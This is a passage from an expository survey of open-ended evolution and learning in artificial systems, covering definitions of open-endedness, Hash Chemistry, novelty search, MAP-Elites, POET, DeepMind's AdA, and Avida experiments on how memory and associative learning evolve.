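Soros later tested the first three conditions in Chromaria, a world of coloured circles. A circle must find a region that matches its colour before it can reproduce. It then plants itself there and alters the colours that later circles encounter. Dolson and colleagues report that when Soros removed the conditions, she found strong evidence that Chromaria needed all three even to produce change and novelty. This may not be true of other worlds.

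These conditions may not be sufficient. Taylor's *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* discusses a simple system that its designer, Arend Hintze, presented in 2019 as satisfying every requirement anyone had proposed. Hintze did not conclude that the problem was solved, but argued that researchers should properly define complexity and diversity, which he considered the crucial features.

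### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, offer a definition that applies to any system, evolutionary or not. The system produces a sequence of *artifacts*, which can be organisms, programs, strategies or anything else an observer looks at. The observer has a statistical model that learns from past artifacts and predicts later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the loss, or prediction error, on artifact T for an observer who has seen the artifacts up to number t, and let E stand for the average over chance. A system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

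**Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

**Learnability:** for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that whenever the observer stops learning, some later artifact will be harder to predict than the ones before it. Learnability means that seeing more of the past always makes a given later artifact easier to predict. The made-up losses below show how the two conditions work together.

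| System | Artifacts seen | Loss on 4th | Loss on 5th | Loss on 6th | Loss on 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended system | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Random noise | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Unrelated channels | 1 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

In the open-ended system, losses rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

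A screen of random noise is learnable, because the observer gradually finds out how often each brightness occurs. But every frame comes from the same distribution, so an observer who has stopped learning finds the seventh frame no harder to predict than the fourth, and the noise fails the test for novelty.

The last system is a screen that switches to an unrelated channel for each artifact. It can still be novel even though the sixth artifact is easier to predict than the fifth, because novelty requires only that a harder one comes eventually. Earlier channels give no information about the next, so the losses stay the same down each column and the system is not learnable.

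### How the verdict depends on the observer

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the role of the observer with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn anything from the designs. A student of aerospace engineering finds them new and can learn from them, so the system is open-ended for the student. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft can understand the designs but finds nothing new in them.

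The observer's choice of loss also matters, because it determines which features count as interesting. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that produces ever-longer bit strings as trivial. Suppose the bits are random. An observer who adds up the error over the whole string finds longer strings harder to predict, since each extra bit is another coin toss, and also gets slightly better at estimating how often a 1 occurs. The system is therefore open-ended for this observer, while an observer who averages the error per bit finds only noise.

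Whether a system counts as open-ended can also depend on the time horizon. A person who reads increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles keeps finding new material that earlier articles help to explain, until memory fails. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule. Hughes and colleagues therefore call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time limit. They estimated this limit at about one month of training for AdA, an agent that learned to solve generated tasks in a 3D world.

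They also count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended for human observers. Its successive strategies surprised experts, who could improve by studying them, but AlphaGo then found new strategies that beat the experts again. All of these strategies were for one board game, so a system can meet the definition without becoming more general.

### Fixed environments and limited encodings

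*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) states that most artificial evolutionary systems plateau in complexity. One explanation is that their environments do not change, so organisms eventually have nothing left to adapt to.

Experiments by Dolson and colleagues partly support this explanation. The researchers evolved strings of 20 bits in a simple model where the effect of each bit on fitness depends on three others. By the end, all but one of the baseline populations had stopped producing novelty. In another set of runs, they switched between two sets of fitness values every 500 generations, so the populations had only two environments to adapt to. Each switch caused a burst of change that soon faded, and novelty at the end was no higher than in the baseline.

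In Avida, the trend in complexity depended on what the environment rewarded. Without logic tasks, complexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off as selection favoured shorter, more efficient copying code. With rewards for logic tasks, complexity was still rising when the runs ended. Novelty declined gradually, probably because useful mutations became harder to find.

Runs may also stall because the encoding sets a ceiling. The 20-bit strings could have at most 20 informative sites, and most populations reached that number and stopped. Populations with 100-bit strings went much higher. Any finite deterministic world has a similar limit. A row of eight cells that are each on or off has only 256 states, so under a fixed rule it must start repeating within 256 steps. *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata* (2020) uses this limit to define unbounded evolution.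 An isolated row can never exceed it, but a row that interacts with a second one can, because the second row keeps changing the conditions. The pair has 65,536 states, so it has a limit too.

ToLSim shows that an infinite number of possible genes is not enough for open-ended evolution. Its inherited properties can take any positive value, yet it still failed the test. Mutation can increase an agent's speed, for example, but it cannot give the agent a property that the designers did not include.

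### Hash Chemistry and the cardinality leap

The complexity scientist Hiroki Sayama has tried to raise the limit on what evolution can produce while also giving it something to find. In the interview *The Art of Making Things Evolve*, he compares his approach to chemistry, where about a hundred elements can form an essentially infinite number of molecules. When simple parts can combine into larger wholes, the number of possible wholes grows enormously with their size, an expansion he calls a *cardinality leap*.

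A world with so many possible patterns needs a way to score all of them, including those nobody has imagined. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. With 1,000 types of cell, there are 1,000 patterns of one cell and a million patterns of two cells side by side. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best single cell scores about 0.999 and the best pair about 0.999999. Larger patterns therefore always offer a chance of a higher score.

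Horiguchi and Sayama describe five versions. In the original, particles in a continuous space crowded together until the computation became very slow, which limited growth in complexity. A version without space compared randomly chosen groups of particles. The groups kept adapting and growing, but diversity was low. A version on a grid had the same vast number of possible patterns but no explicit rule for where one individual ended and another began, and it showed no meaningful adaptation or growth. So a large space of possibilities does not help much if selection has no stable individuals to act on.

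The fourth version treats each connected group of occupied cells as an individual. In each competition, the computer picks two occupied cells at random and scores the groups they belong to. The higher-scoring group copies itself over the other, with some deaths and mutations among the copied cells. Horiguchi and Sayama report that this version combined continuous adaptation, growth in size, diversity and spatial interaction. The average hash score rose and then fell because patterns in the crowded grid began to damage each other, so a high score was no longer enough to succeed.

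### Interaction and computing power

The fifth version tests whether worlds stall because their organisms interact too little or in the wrong way. Horiguchi and Sayama varied how far apart two competing patterns could be, and how often the computer scored the two patterns jointly instead of separately. With joint scoring, a pattern's success depends on its opponent, so even if A can beat B and B can beat C, A may not be able to beat C. They tried 60 combinations, with 30 runs of 2,000 steps each.

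Both changes increased the number of runs in which a population became established. Local competition produced larger patterns. Variety was greatest when about 40 per cent of competitions used joint scoring. When all of them used it, patterns stayed small and simple because no pattern was reliably better than another, so selection could not accumulate improvements. The results support the view that interaction causes continued novelty, but only at moderate levels and over short runs.

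Dolson and colleagues found a similar limit in their experiments with bit strings. When they penalised organisms for resembling others, several types coexisted and the population kept changing, but the penalty had not produced more novelty than the baseline by the end. The population was apparently cycling through genomes it had already found.

There is less evidence on the effect of computing power. In Avida, increasing the population from 500 to 2,000 had little effect on the amount of change without logic tasks and a slight effect with them. It is hard to predict the effect of a billionfold increase from a fourfold one. Horiguchi and Sayama used graphics processors to run Hash Chemistry on much larger grids and found that populations either stay compact or, after a chance event, begin runaway growth dominated by ever larger patterns. The size of the grid controls this transition.

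More space therefore changed the kind of behaviour, but the runaway growth is weak evidence of open-endedness. Horiguchi and Sayama trace the growth partly to the sampling rule, which picks cells, so a pattern of 100 cells enters competitions 100 times as often as a pattern of one cell. The scores also have a ceiling, because this version uses a 32-bit hash with about 4.3 billion possible values, while four cells in a row can form a trillion patterns. Sayama says in the interview that open-ended evolution "has not been truly achieved yet".

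### Measures that mislead

A run can also appear to stall, or to flourish, because of what the researcher chose to count. Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026) give several examples in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*. Each living cell in their grid has its own 44-parameter neural network, which reads the neighbouring cells and determines the cell's next state. Cells regularly adopt a mutated copy of a living neighbour's network, which is the only way an empty cell can come to life. There is no fitness function, but a cell dies if its network's output falls below a threshold.

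The team ran 24 configurations five times each, on a grid of 200 by 200 cells, for 1,000 generations. The population survived all five runs in 20 configurations and died out within a few tens of generations in the other four. Those four combined a lifespan of four generations with frequent replacement of networks, so cells rarely kept a working network long enough to pass it on. In a configuration with no limit on lifespan, the grid filled up, few cells died, and the number of distinct genomes rose and then fell.

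How much diversity the team found depended on the measure:

- One measure compares each cell with the median cell. It stayed near its maximum even when a single type had taken over the grid.
- A count based on three of each network's 40 mutable weights missed most genetic change. At the mutation rate of the long runs, a copying event alters at least one of the 40 weights 55 per cent of the time, but one of the three only 6 per cent of the time.
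- A count based on all the weights has the opposite weakness, since any altered weight makes a genome "new" even if the cell behaves as before.

In smaller runs, a low mutation rate produced many visible types of cell but few genomes, while a high rate produced many genomes but one dominant visible type. Jain and colleagues suggest that accumulated mutations push the networks' outputs to their extremes, where cells with different genomes look alike. The team also rounded each cell's state to one decimal place, which allowed at most 6 or 11 visible types. They describe the continuing genetic novelty as drift, not adaptation, and do not claim that the system meets any formal criterion of open-endedness.

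Bedau and colleagues acknowledged that their statistics cannot directly detect a new kind of component. They expected major innovations to show up anyway, as the origin of multicellular life would in a count of cell types. That expectation is plausible for large innovations, but it is less reassuring for a world like ToLSim, where the researchers counted only the values of individual properties.

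### A society of language-model agents

*TerraLingua* argues that runs also stall because classic artificial worlds are too "thin", with physics or cell rules that have little meaning for organisms to build on. Its own world gives the organisms language. Agents run by a language model move around a grid, gather energy, talk, reproduce and die. They can also write texts that remain after their death and that other agents can read and modify.

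The language model does not change during a run, so complexity has to accumulate in the texts rather than in the agents. The project's team, from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas, reports cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government, and branching families of texts, with later texts building on earlier ones. Runs diverged, and the team traced the differences to particular inventions and forms of organisation.

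*TerraLingua* analysed its runs with an "AI Anthropologist", a set of language models that reads the records without influencing the agents. It can describe behaviour in categories that nobody listed before the run, which partly avoids the problem of choosing components in advance. But the agents and the Anthropologist both learned from human writing. An agent that proposes a government may be repeating an idea from its training data, and the Anthropologist can recognise such an idea more easily than one with no human precedent. *TerraLingua* shows that written records let a society build on earlier work, but the results do not establish how long this could continue.

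### Whether a number can capture open-endedness

*On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2024) argues that attempts to quantify open-endedness are misguided. Any measure depends on a model of what the system does, and an open-ended system will eventually do something that neither the model nor the measure covers. The paper recommends studying the mechanisms that produce novelty instead.

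They demonstrated the problem on eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of code copy one another and parasites evolve. They started with general measures but had to develop others specifically for the innovations they found in the arms race with parasites. Channon and colleagues take this to mean that researchers will need both general and specialized measures.

Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree, and hold that measuring open-endedness is possible and important. In their definition the observer's model keeps learning, which answers part of the objection because the measure is not tied to one fixed description of the system. However, they require the observer to fix the loss function in advance, without knowledge of the system. If the loss covers only the organisms' movements, and the organisms begin to exchange signals, the observer can learn about the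 signals only through their effect on movement.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise a different objection to the definition, which is that an agent might produce new and learnable strategies forever without getting better at anything. They propose measuring useful information instead, and develop this measure for *bandits*, mathematical models of repeated choice named after slot machines. At each step, an agent chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on θ, the unknown facts about the environment.

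The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ is the smallest amount of information about θ that an agent needs in order to choose an action A with an expected reward of at least ρ:

B(ρ) = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A whose expected reward is at least ρ.

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information, or how much the choice of action reveals about θ, and "inf" means the greatest lower bound. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the run so far, keeps growing in proportion to time.

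Eight slot machines fail this test because three bits are enough to identify the best one. Infinitely many machines also fail if their payouts are independent, meaning that learning about one machine reveals nothing about the others. The average bit-equivalent can then grow no faster than the logarithm of time, so each doubling of the run raises the limit by at most one bit.

Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that passes. It amounts to an infinite row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. Turning on an unknown switch lowers the total by 1 on average, but about 16 per cent of switches have positive values. The agent can therefore always increase its reward by finding more of them, and each one takes more information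 to find. A variant whose reward can never exceed 1 also passes, which shows that useful knowledge can grow without limit even when rewards are bounded.

This definition excludes endless but useless novelty, which the novelty and learnability conditions allow. But it requires a reward, and Tierra's designers did not specify one. It also does not answer Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection. The agent never runs out of switches to learn about, but they all work the same way, each with a hidden value, and a complete description of what can happen exists before the run begins.

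## Search that rewards novelty and generates its own tasks

Evolution in artificial worlds tends to stall when the organisms have nothing left to adapt to, or when their encoding cannot express anything more. One response is to build a richer world. In 2008 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley instead proposed rewarding organisms directly for doing something new. Later algorithms also invent new tasks so that the organisms still have something to learn.

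### Novelty search

A fitness function can lead a search into a dead end. Researchers call such a function *deceptive*. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates the problem with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. The wearer escapes by pushing the fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards. A search that kept only the candidates closest to escaping would discard that step.

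Novelty search leaves the goal out of selection. The experimenter chooses how to describe behaviour, for example by the place where a robot ends up, and how to measure the distance between two descriptions. The algorithm then scores each new individual x by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over the k nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ.

The neighbours come from the current population and from an *archive*, a permanent list of individuals whose novelty scores exceeded a threshold when they appeared. The archive discourages the search from returning to behaviours that have disappeared from the population.

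Suppose earlier walkers on a line ended at 0, +2, +2 and +4, and k is 2. A new walker that ends at +6 is 2 and 4 places from its nearest neighbours, so it scores 3. One that ends at −6 is 6 and 8 places away, so it scores 7. The fitness function would have removed the second walker at once, but novelty search ranks it higher as a parent.

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot, using six sensors that measure the distance to walls and four that show the direction of the goal. One search rewarded robots for ending close to the goal, another rewarded them for ending far from where other robots had ended, and a third chose parents at random. All three searches mutated the networks in the same way, starting with simple ones and gradually adding nodes and connections. The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, so a robot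 must first move away from the goal to reach it.

| Maze | Runs solved when rewarding closeness to the goal | When rewarding novelty | When choosing parents at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | no runs |

Novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average to solve the medium maze, while goal-driven search needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, goal-driven search did no better than choosing parents at random.

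Novelty search failed without the outer walls because a robot could end somewhere new by wandering off into empty space, without learning anything about the maze. It also did worse, solving 11 of 40 runs, when Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, which made a robot in a dead end look the same as one at an equal distance on the right path. Recording 200 positions along the route worked about as well as recording only the last one, so the description did not have to be minimal.

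Describing behaviour by final position suits a maze because the task is to reach a place. The experimenters therefore used their knowledge of the task to choose this description rather than to write a fitness function. They still decided which behaviours counted as different, but no longer which differences were improvements.

### MAP-Elites and the elbow-walking robot

Novelty search keeps any walker whose behaviour is new, however clumsy. *Quality-diversity* algorithms look for the best example of each kind of behaviour. MAP-Elites, for example, divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the highest-scoring individual so far in each cell. It mutates an individual from the grid and measures the offspring's behaviour and score. The offspring takes the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring individual. Offspring often land in a different cell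 from their parent, so a good gait of one kind can lead to a good gait of another.

Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, describe how Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites to evolve a large repertoire of gaits for a six-legged walking robot. MAP-Elites sorted the gaits into a grid by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. Dividing each share into five bands would give a grid of 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. If the robot was damaged, it could quickly find another gait that still worked.

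One cell was for gaits in which the feet never touch the ground. The team thought such a gait impossible, but the algorithm found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues included the case in their 2018 collection of surprising results. In Banzhaf's terms, this was novelty within a model, because the designers had defined the cell and were wrong only about whether any gait could fill it.

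### How POET invents terrains

Stanley and colleagues expect both kinds of algorithm to stop producing anything interesting within days, because a maze has only so many places to go and a robot has only so many sensible ways to walk. In nature, they argue, solutions also create new problems and opportunities. Trees were a successful way to survive, and once they existed, giraffes could survive by reaching their leaves. An algorithm that could do what nature does would have to generate problems as well as solutions.

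A team at Uber AI Labs built such an algorithm, which *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes. POET evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, and each course has its own walker, controlled by a neural network. A run starts with flat ground and a network with random weights, then repeats four steps:

1. **Mutate terrains.** When a walker scores at least 200 on its course, POET can copy the course and randomly change its settings. These control the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground.
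2. **Filter by difficulty.** POET tries the parent course's walker on each new course and keeps only courses on which it scores between 50 and 300. Lower scores suggest that the course is too hard to learn from, and higher ones that it is too easy. POET gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones, and it retires the oldest courses when the population is full.
3. **Optimise walkers.** On every course, the computer tests 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and shifts its weights towards the versions that did well.
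4. **Transfer walkers.** At regular intervals, POET tests walkers from the other courses, and if one of them does better than the current walker, a copy takes its place.

In one POET run, a walker learned to cross flat ground in a crouch, since nothing on the course required it to stand. POET then generated a new course from this one, adding small stumps, and a copy of the walker kept stumbling there until it learned to stand up and jump. When POET moved the upright walker back to the flat course and trained it further, it scored 349. The crouching walker reached 309 with the same amount of computation.

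### Comparison with direct optimisation

The Uber team then took five difficult courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers on them directly, with the same optimisation method. The best score from five attempts on each course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, against a pass mark of 230. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling and none for standing still.

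For a fairer comparison, the team also trained walkers on a sequence of courses that started with flat ground and moved step by step towards the target course, with as much computation as POET had used to solve it. This often worked at the easiest of three levels of difficulty, but not at the two harder ones. POET solved no courses at the hardest level when the team switched off transfer. With transfer on, about half of the attempts to replace a walker succeeded.

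These comparisons favour POET because the team chose the test courses from those it had already solved, so courses on which it failed could not count against it. The experiments show that POET solved courses that more direct training did not, but not that it would solve a course chosen in advance. The team acknowledges that POET does not guarantee this.

In the 2019 version, the designers chose the types of obstacles and set their maximum values. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these settings with a second neural network, which generates the terrain by taking a horizontal position and returning the height of the ground there. Mutation can add nodes and connections to this network, so in theory it can produce a landscape of any shape.

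Landscapes without named obstacles are harder to compare, so the new version of POET compares how the walkers rank on each one. A walker that always holds one leg high wastes energy on flat ground and ranks last there, but it may rank first among tall stumps. If the rankings on two landscapes are very different, the landscapes probably pose different problems. This method doesn't require a description of the obstacles, so POET could use it in a world that has nothing to do with walking.

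Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers and that some walker eventually solved. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In the enhanced version, it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000, although slightly more slowly than at first. A more expressive encoding therefore delayed the stall, as we would expect if limited encodings cause stalls. Wang and colleagues still expect the count to level off eventually, when there are no new landscapes left that this walker could physically cross.

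### AdA and its 25 billion tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes AdA (Adaptive Agent), which learns in a much larger set of tasks. Its world, XLand2, combines three-dimensional landscapes with games that each have a goal and rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with other objects when the two come near each other. When the rules are hidden, the agent must find them by experiment.

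The agent gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones. During training, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of its network to strengthen behaviour that earns reward. Training in effect gives the network a way of learning, because the weights stay fixed in tests and any improvement from one attempt to the next comes from what the agent has stored in memory.

XLand2 allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. The team created a pool of 25 billion by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. At any given moment, most tasks in the pool are too hard or too easy to be useful, so the system keeps a list of those from which the agent seems likely to learn most. It tests new tasks picked at random from the pool, rather than mutating earlier ones as POET does, and a promising task replaces the least useful one on the list. The tasks on the list became more complex as the agent improved,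 although nobody had programmed the system to choose complex ones.

On 30 new hand-written tasks, AdA improved over successive attempts about as fast as human players did, though each did better than the other on some tasks. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand2.

Hughes and colleagues attribute AdA's plateau after about a month of training to limited task richness and network size. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, but the number of tasks is a poor measure of their variety. AdA trained on billions of combinations of the same kinds of rules and objects and still did not learn to use a tool that those tasks almost never required.

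### AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, who worked on both MAP-Elites and POET, has proposed the most ambitious use of such methods. AI researchers usually look for the components of an intelligent machine and expect to put them together later. In 2019 Clune argued that it might be faster to build an *AI-generating algorithm*, which starts from something simple and discovers the components itself. His proposal has three pillars:

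- The algorithm searches for the architecture of the network, which earlier researchers designed by hand.
- It also searches for the learning method that the network will use.
- It generates the environments in which the network learns.

POET is an attempt at the third pillar. AdA contributes to the second pillar because it learned how to learn from repeated attempts, and to the third through its automatic choice of tasks. People designed the network architecture in both cases.

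Stanley and colleagues give two reasons for taking this route seriously. Evolution on Earth produced human intelligence once, though nothing directed it toward that result. It may also be easier to write the process than its product, since a short program might describe how evolution works, while nobody can write down a human brain. The first reason shows that the route exists, but not how long it takes or how often it succeeds. The second depends on how much of Earth's environment the program would have to include.

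### The case for unplanned stepping stones

All these algorithms rest on the argument that an ambitious result depends on earlier results that do not resemble it, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones they will be. A search that rewards resemblance to the goal therefore discards these stepping stones. Collecting new results for their own sake means keeping many useless ones, but it makes the search more likely to have the right stepping stone when it is needed.

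Wang and colleagues support this with the history of technology. The microwave oven came from radar research, and the computer did not come from attempts to make a faster abacus. Picbreeder, a website where people breed images, is another popular example. These examples are persuasive but selective, because inventions that people reached by planning make less interesting stories.

Experiments are better evidence, and they only partly support the argument. The hard maze and the POET comparisons fit it well. EQU fits it less well because, although some steps towards EQU looked like setbacks, the function evolved only when Lenski and colleagues rewarded simpler ones. Planned stepping stones can evidently work when the planner understands the problem. Nobody understands how to build a mind as well as Lenski's team understood EQU, so the argument is stronger for building minds.

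Anyone who accepts this argument must also give up planning the search's route and, to some extent, its destination. Wang and colleagues welcome this, and look forward to algorithms that "will not tell us our destinations ahead of time".

### Widening the space of tasks

All of these systems choose tasks from a space that people wrote. POET's designers chose the walker's body, and even in the enhanced version every task is to cross a landscape. XLand2's designers chose its objects and the form of its rules. The same limit applies to programs that improve by playing against themselves. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* remarks that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go will produce an AI that writes poetry and invents mathematics. On this view, the algorithms thoroughly explore the space people designed but cannot go beyond it.

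One reply is to let the algorithm write its tasks as computer code, which can describe anything a computer can simulate. Another is to use a learned *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen next and so can serve as a simulator. Hughes and colleagues cite Genie, which learned from video, and suggest that such models could supply far more tasks, and more realistic ones, than hand-built worlds. They also propose using the internet as an environment, since people keep adding to it.

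These replies weaken the objection considerably. If a program can invent both the world and the goal, its designers can no longer list the kinds of task it may pose, so they cannot easily estimate the odds of different results. Humans still have a looser influence, because a world model imitates the recordings it learned from, and the program that writes the code has usually learned from human code.

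### Models that judge what is interesting

Tasks are harder to select from a larger space. Code can describe endless trivial tasks, such as the same obstacle course in a slightly different colour, and a simple measure of novelty may count each as new. Hughes and colleagues regard finding things that are both new and interesting to people as the main difficulty in the field's history. They think *foundation models*, large models trained on broad collections of human data, can help because they have learned human ideas of what is interesting.

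In OMNI-EPIC (2024), a language model uses an archive of earlier tasks to write the code for a new one, including the simulated world and the reward. A model then judges whether the task is interestingly different from similar ones in the archive. If it is, an ordinary learning algorithm trains an agent on it, and the language model uses the result when it proposes the next task. Language models can also rewrite the agents' code.

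ASAL, the automated search for artificial life, applies a similar idea to whole artificial worlds. It runs simulations with different rules and feeds the resulting images to a model trained to match images with text. It can search for worlds that fit a written description, worlds that keep producing images unlike their earlier ones, or a set of worlds that differ from each other.

A judge of this kind would probably reject the robots that wandered out of the maze. But, like the AI Anthropologist in *TerraLingua*, it may overlook results with no human precedent, and those matter most to the question of intelligence nobody can anticipate.

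### Multi-Scale Path Divergence

In *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (June 2026), Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin also object that such neural-network judgments come without an explanation and have no clear connection to physical theories of complexity. They propose an explicit formula instead, called Multi-Scale Path Divergence (MSPD).

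For each short window of time, the computer first compares the movements of pairs of particles and averages the differences. If a share p of the particles moves one way and the rest another, the average is 2p(1 − p)D, where D is the distance between the two kinds of movement. The average is 0 when all particles move alike and 0.5D when they divide evenly.

Successive windows give a series of these averages. The computer then smooths the series over longer and longer blocks of time and measures how much each round of smoothing changes it:

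‖a − b‖² / (‖a‖² + η²)

Here a is the series at one level of smoothing, b is the next smoother version stretched to the same length, ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a, and η is a small constant that prevents very weak signals from scoring highly. MSPD is a weighted average of this fraction over all levels. The following made-up series all have an average of 1. The scores leave out η and give both levels equal weight.

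| Series | Change from single windows to pairs | Change from pairs to all four | MSPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A world with a constant mixture of movements therefore scores 0, however varied the mixture is. In tests on artificial data, random motion and a single moving blob scored close to 0, while a blob that split into separately moving groups scored highest.

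The team then searched for rules with high MSPD in Flow-Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life in which the total amount of matter stays the same. The rules they found scored above the median of matched random rules in 9 of 10 groups, and in 7 of 7 groups in a world of interacting particles. A search can therefore raise the score, at least under the starting conditions and random numbers used in the Flow-Lenia search, but a higher score is useful only if it indicates something else of interest.

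The researchers looked for that in *frustration*, a term physicists use when competing interactions keep a system from settling. They temporarily divided Flow-Lenia worlds into isolated blocks and shuffled regions of the particle worlds, then let both kinds of world keep running. The disturbance changed the later course of high-MSPD worlds more than that of random ones in 8 of 10 and 6 of 7 groups, but neither result was statistically significant at the usual level.

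Akhtyrchenko and colleagues did not compare MSPD directly with ASAL. They had also planned to show that their worlds were as ecologically rich as those found with neural networks, but found no workable way to measure this. The formula also lacks an archive, which is a weakness in a guide to open-ended search. A search for high MSPD can settle on one high-scoring world, whereas novelty search would have to move on.

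## What intelligence has evolved in computers and what a mind would cost

AdA learned the rules of unfamiliar tasks in a few attempts, but people designed its network and reinforcement learning set the weights. Evolution that starts with organisms that only reproduce has produced much simpler abilities, such as counting steps and learning which way a signpost points. Two well-known estimates suggest how far computers are from repeating the evolution of the human mind.

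### A program that counts its steps

To study how memory evolves, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) gave each Avida organism its own grid with a path of cells that contained food. An organism that executed a "sense" instruction received the number 0 on a straight stretch, 2 where the path turned right, 4 where it turned left and −1 off the path. Each new cell on the path doubled the organism's bonus in processor speed, and each step off the path cancelled one doubling. There were four paths, two with only right turns and two with only left turns, and each organism encountered one of them.

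The team started 50 populations with an ancestor that could reproduce but could not move or sense. An organism can discover the end of the path only by stepping off it, so the researchers thought that one wasted step was the best possible result. After about 11,200 generations, one population contained organisms that did better on the right-turning paths by walking a fixed distance and turning round without ever stepping off.

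The code responsible is a loop of 16 instructions. One instruction reads its own position in the genome, which is 128, and stores that number. Each pass through the loop moves the organism one step and adds 1 to a counter that starts at 1. The loop ends when the counter reaches 128, after 127 steps. The researchers happened to draw each right-turning path with exactly 127 steps after the third turn, so the instruction's position encoded that distance.

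This loop took thousands of generations to form. Around generation 1,570, three simultaneous mutations created part of it and cut the organism's fitness by about 3 per cent. A later mutation completed that part and nearly quadrupled the organism's speed. Around generation 9,600, an inserted instruction pushed the position-reading instruction to site 128, and for the first time an organism could follow both right-turning and left-turning paths.

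The counter is a form of memory because its value changes as the organism walks. But the number 127 came from evolution, not from anything the organism had experienced. When Grabowski and colleagues lengthened a right-turning path, the organism still turned back at its usual distance. On an unfamiliar left-turning path, it went the wrong way at the first bend, stopped, and never reproduced.

### Learning what a cue means

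In that world the number 2 always meant "right", so evolution could build its meaning into the genome. Learning is more useful when the meaning of a cue changes between lifetimes but stays the same within one. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) created these conditions in Avida. Each time an organism started on a trail, the computer picked one random number between 1 and 100 to mark left turns and another to mark right turns. An organism could do well by *associative learning*, or linking a cue to the correct response through experience.

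The organisms evolved several strategies. The score below is the number of trail cells an organism visited minus its steps off the trail, divided by the trail's length.

| Strategy | What the organism did at turns | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Error recovery | Tried the same direction every time, and stepped back if it had left the trail | 78–84% |
| Imprinting | Learned a cue early in life and never changed the association | 97–99% |
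| Relearning | Learned a cue, and learned again if the cues changed | 95–97%, on trails where the cues changed |

In the first experiment, 50 populations evolved in each of four environments. Three environments had trails with a predictable start, such as a first turn that was always to the right. Imprinting evolved in some populations in each of these three, about 7 per cent of all 200 populations. In the fourth, the first turns were random, no population evolved learning, and no organism got past the first turn. Pontes and colleagues explain that populations first needed a predictable stretch on which to evolve reflexes such as moving, turning and stepping back, and that learning then built on these reflexes.

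In the second experiment, the two turn cues swapped meanings near the end of each trail. Of 900 populations, 18 evolved some ability to relearn a reversed cue. Organisms from ten of these could handle any number of reversals, although their ancestors had never faced more than one in a lifetime. They were much more adaptable than the step counter, which failed on paths only slightly different from those it had evolved on.

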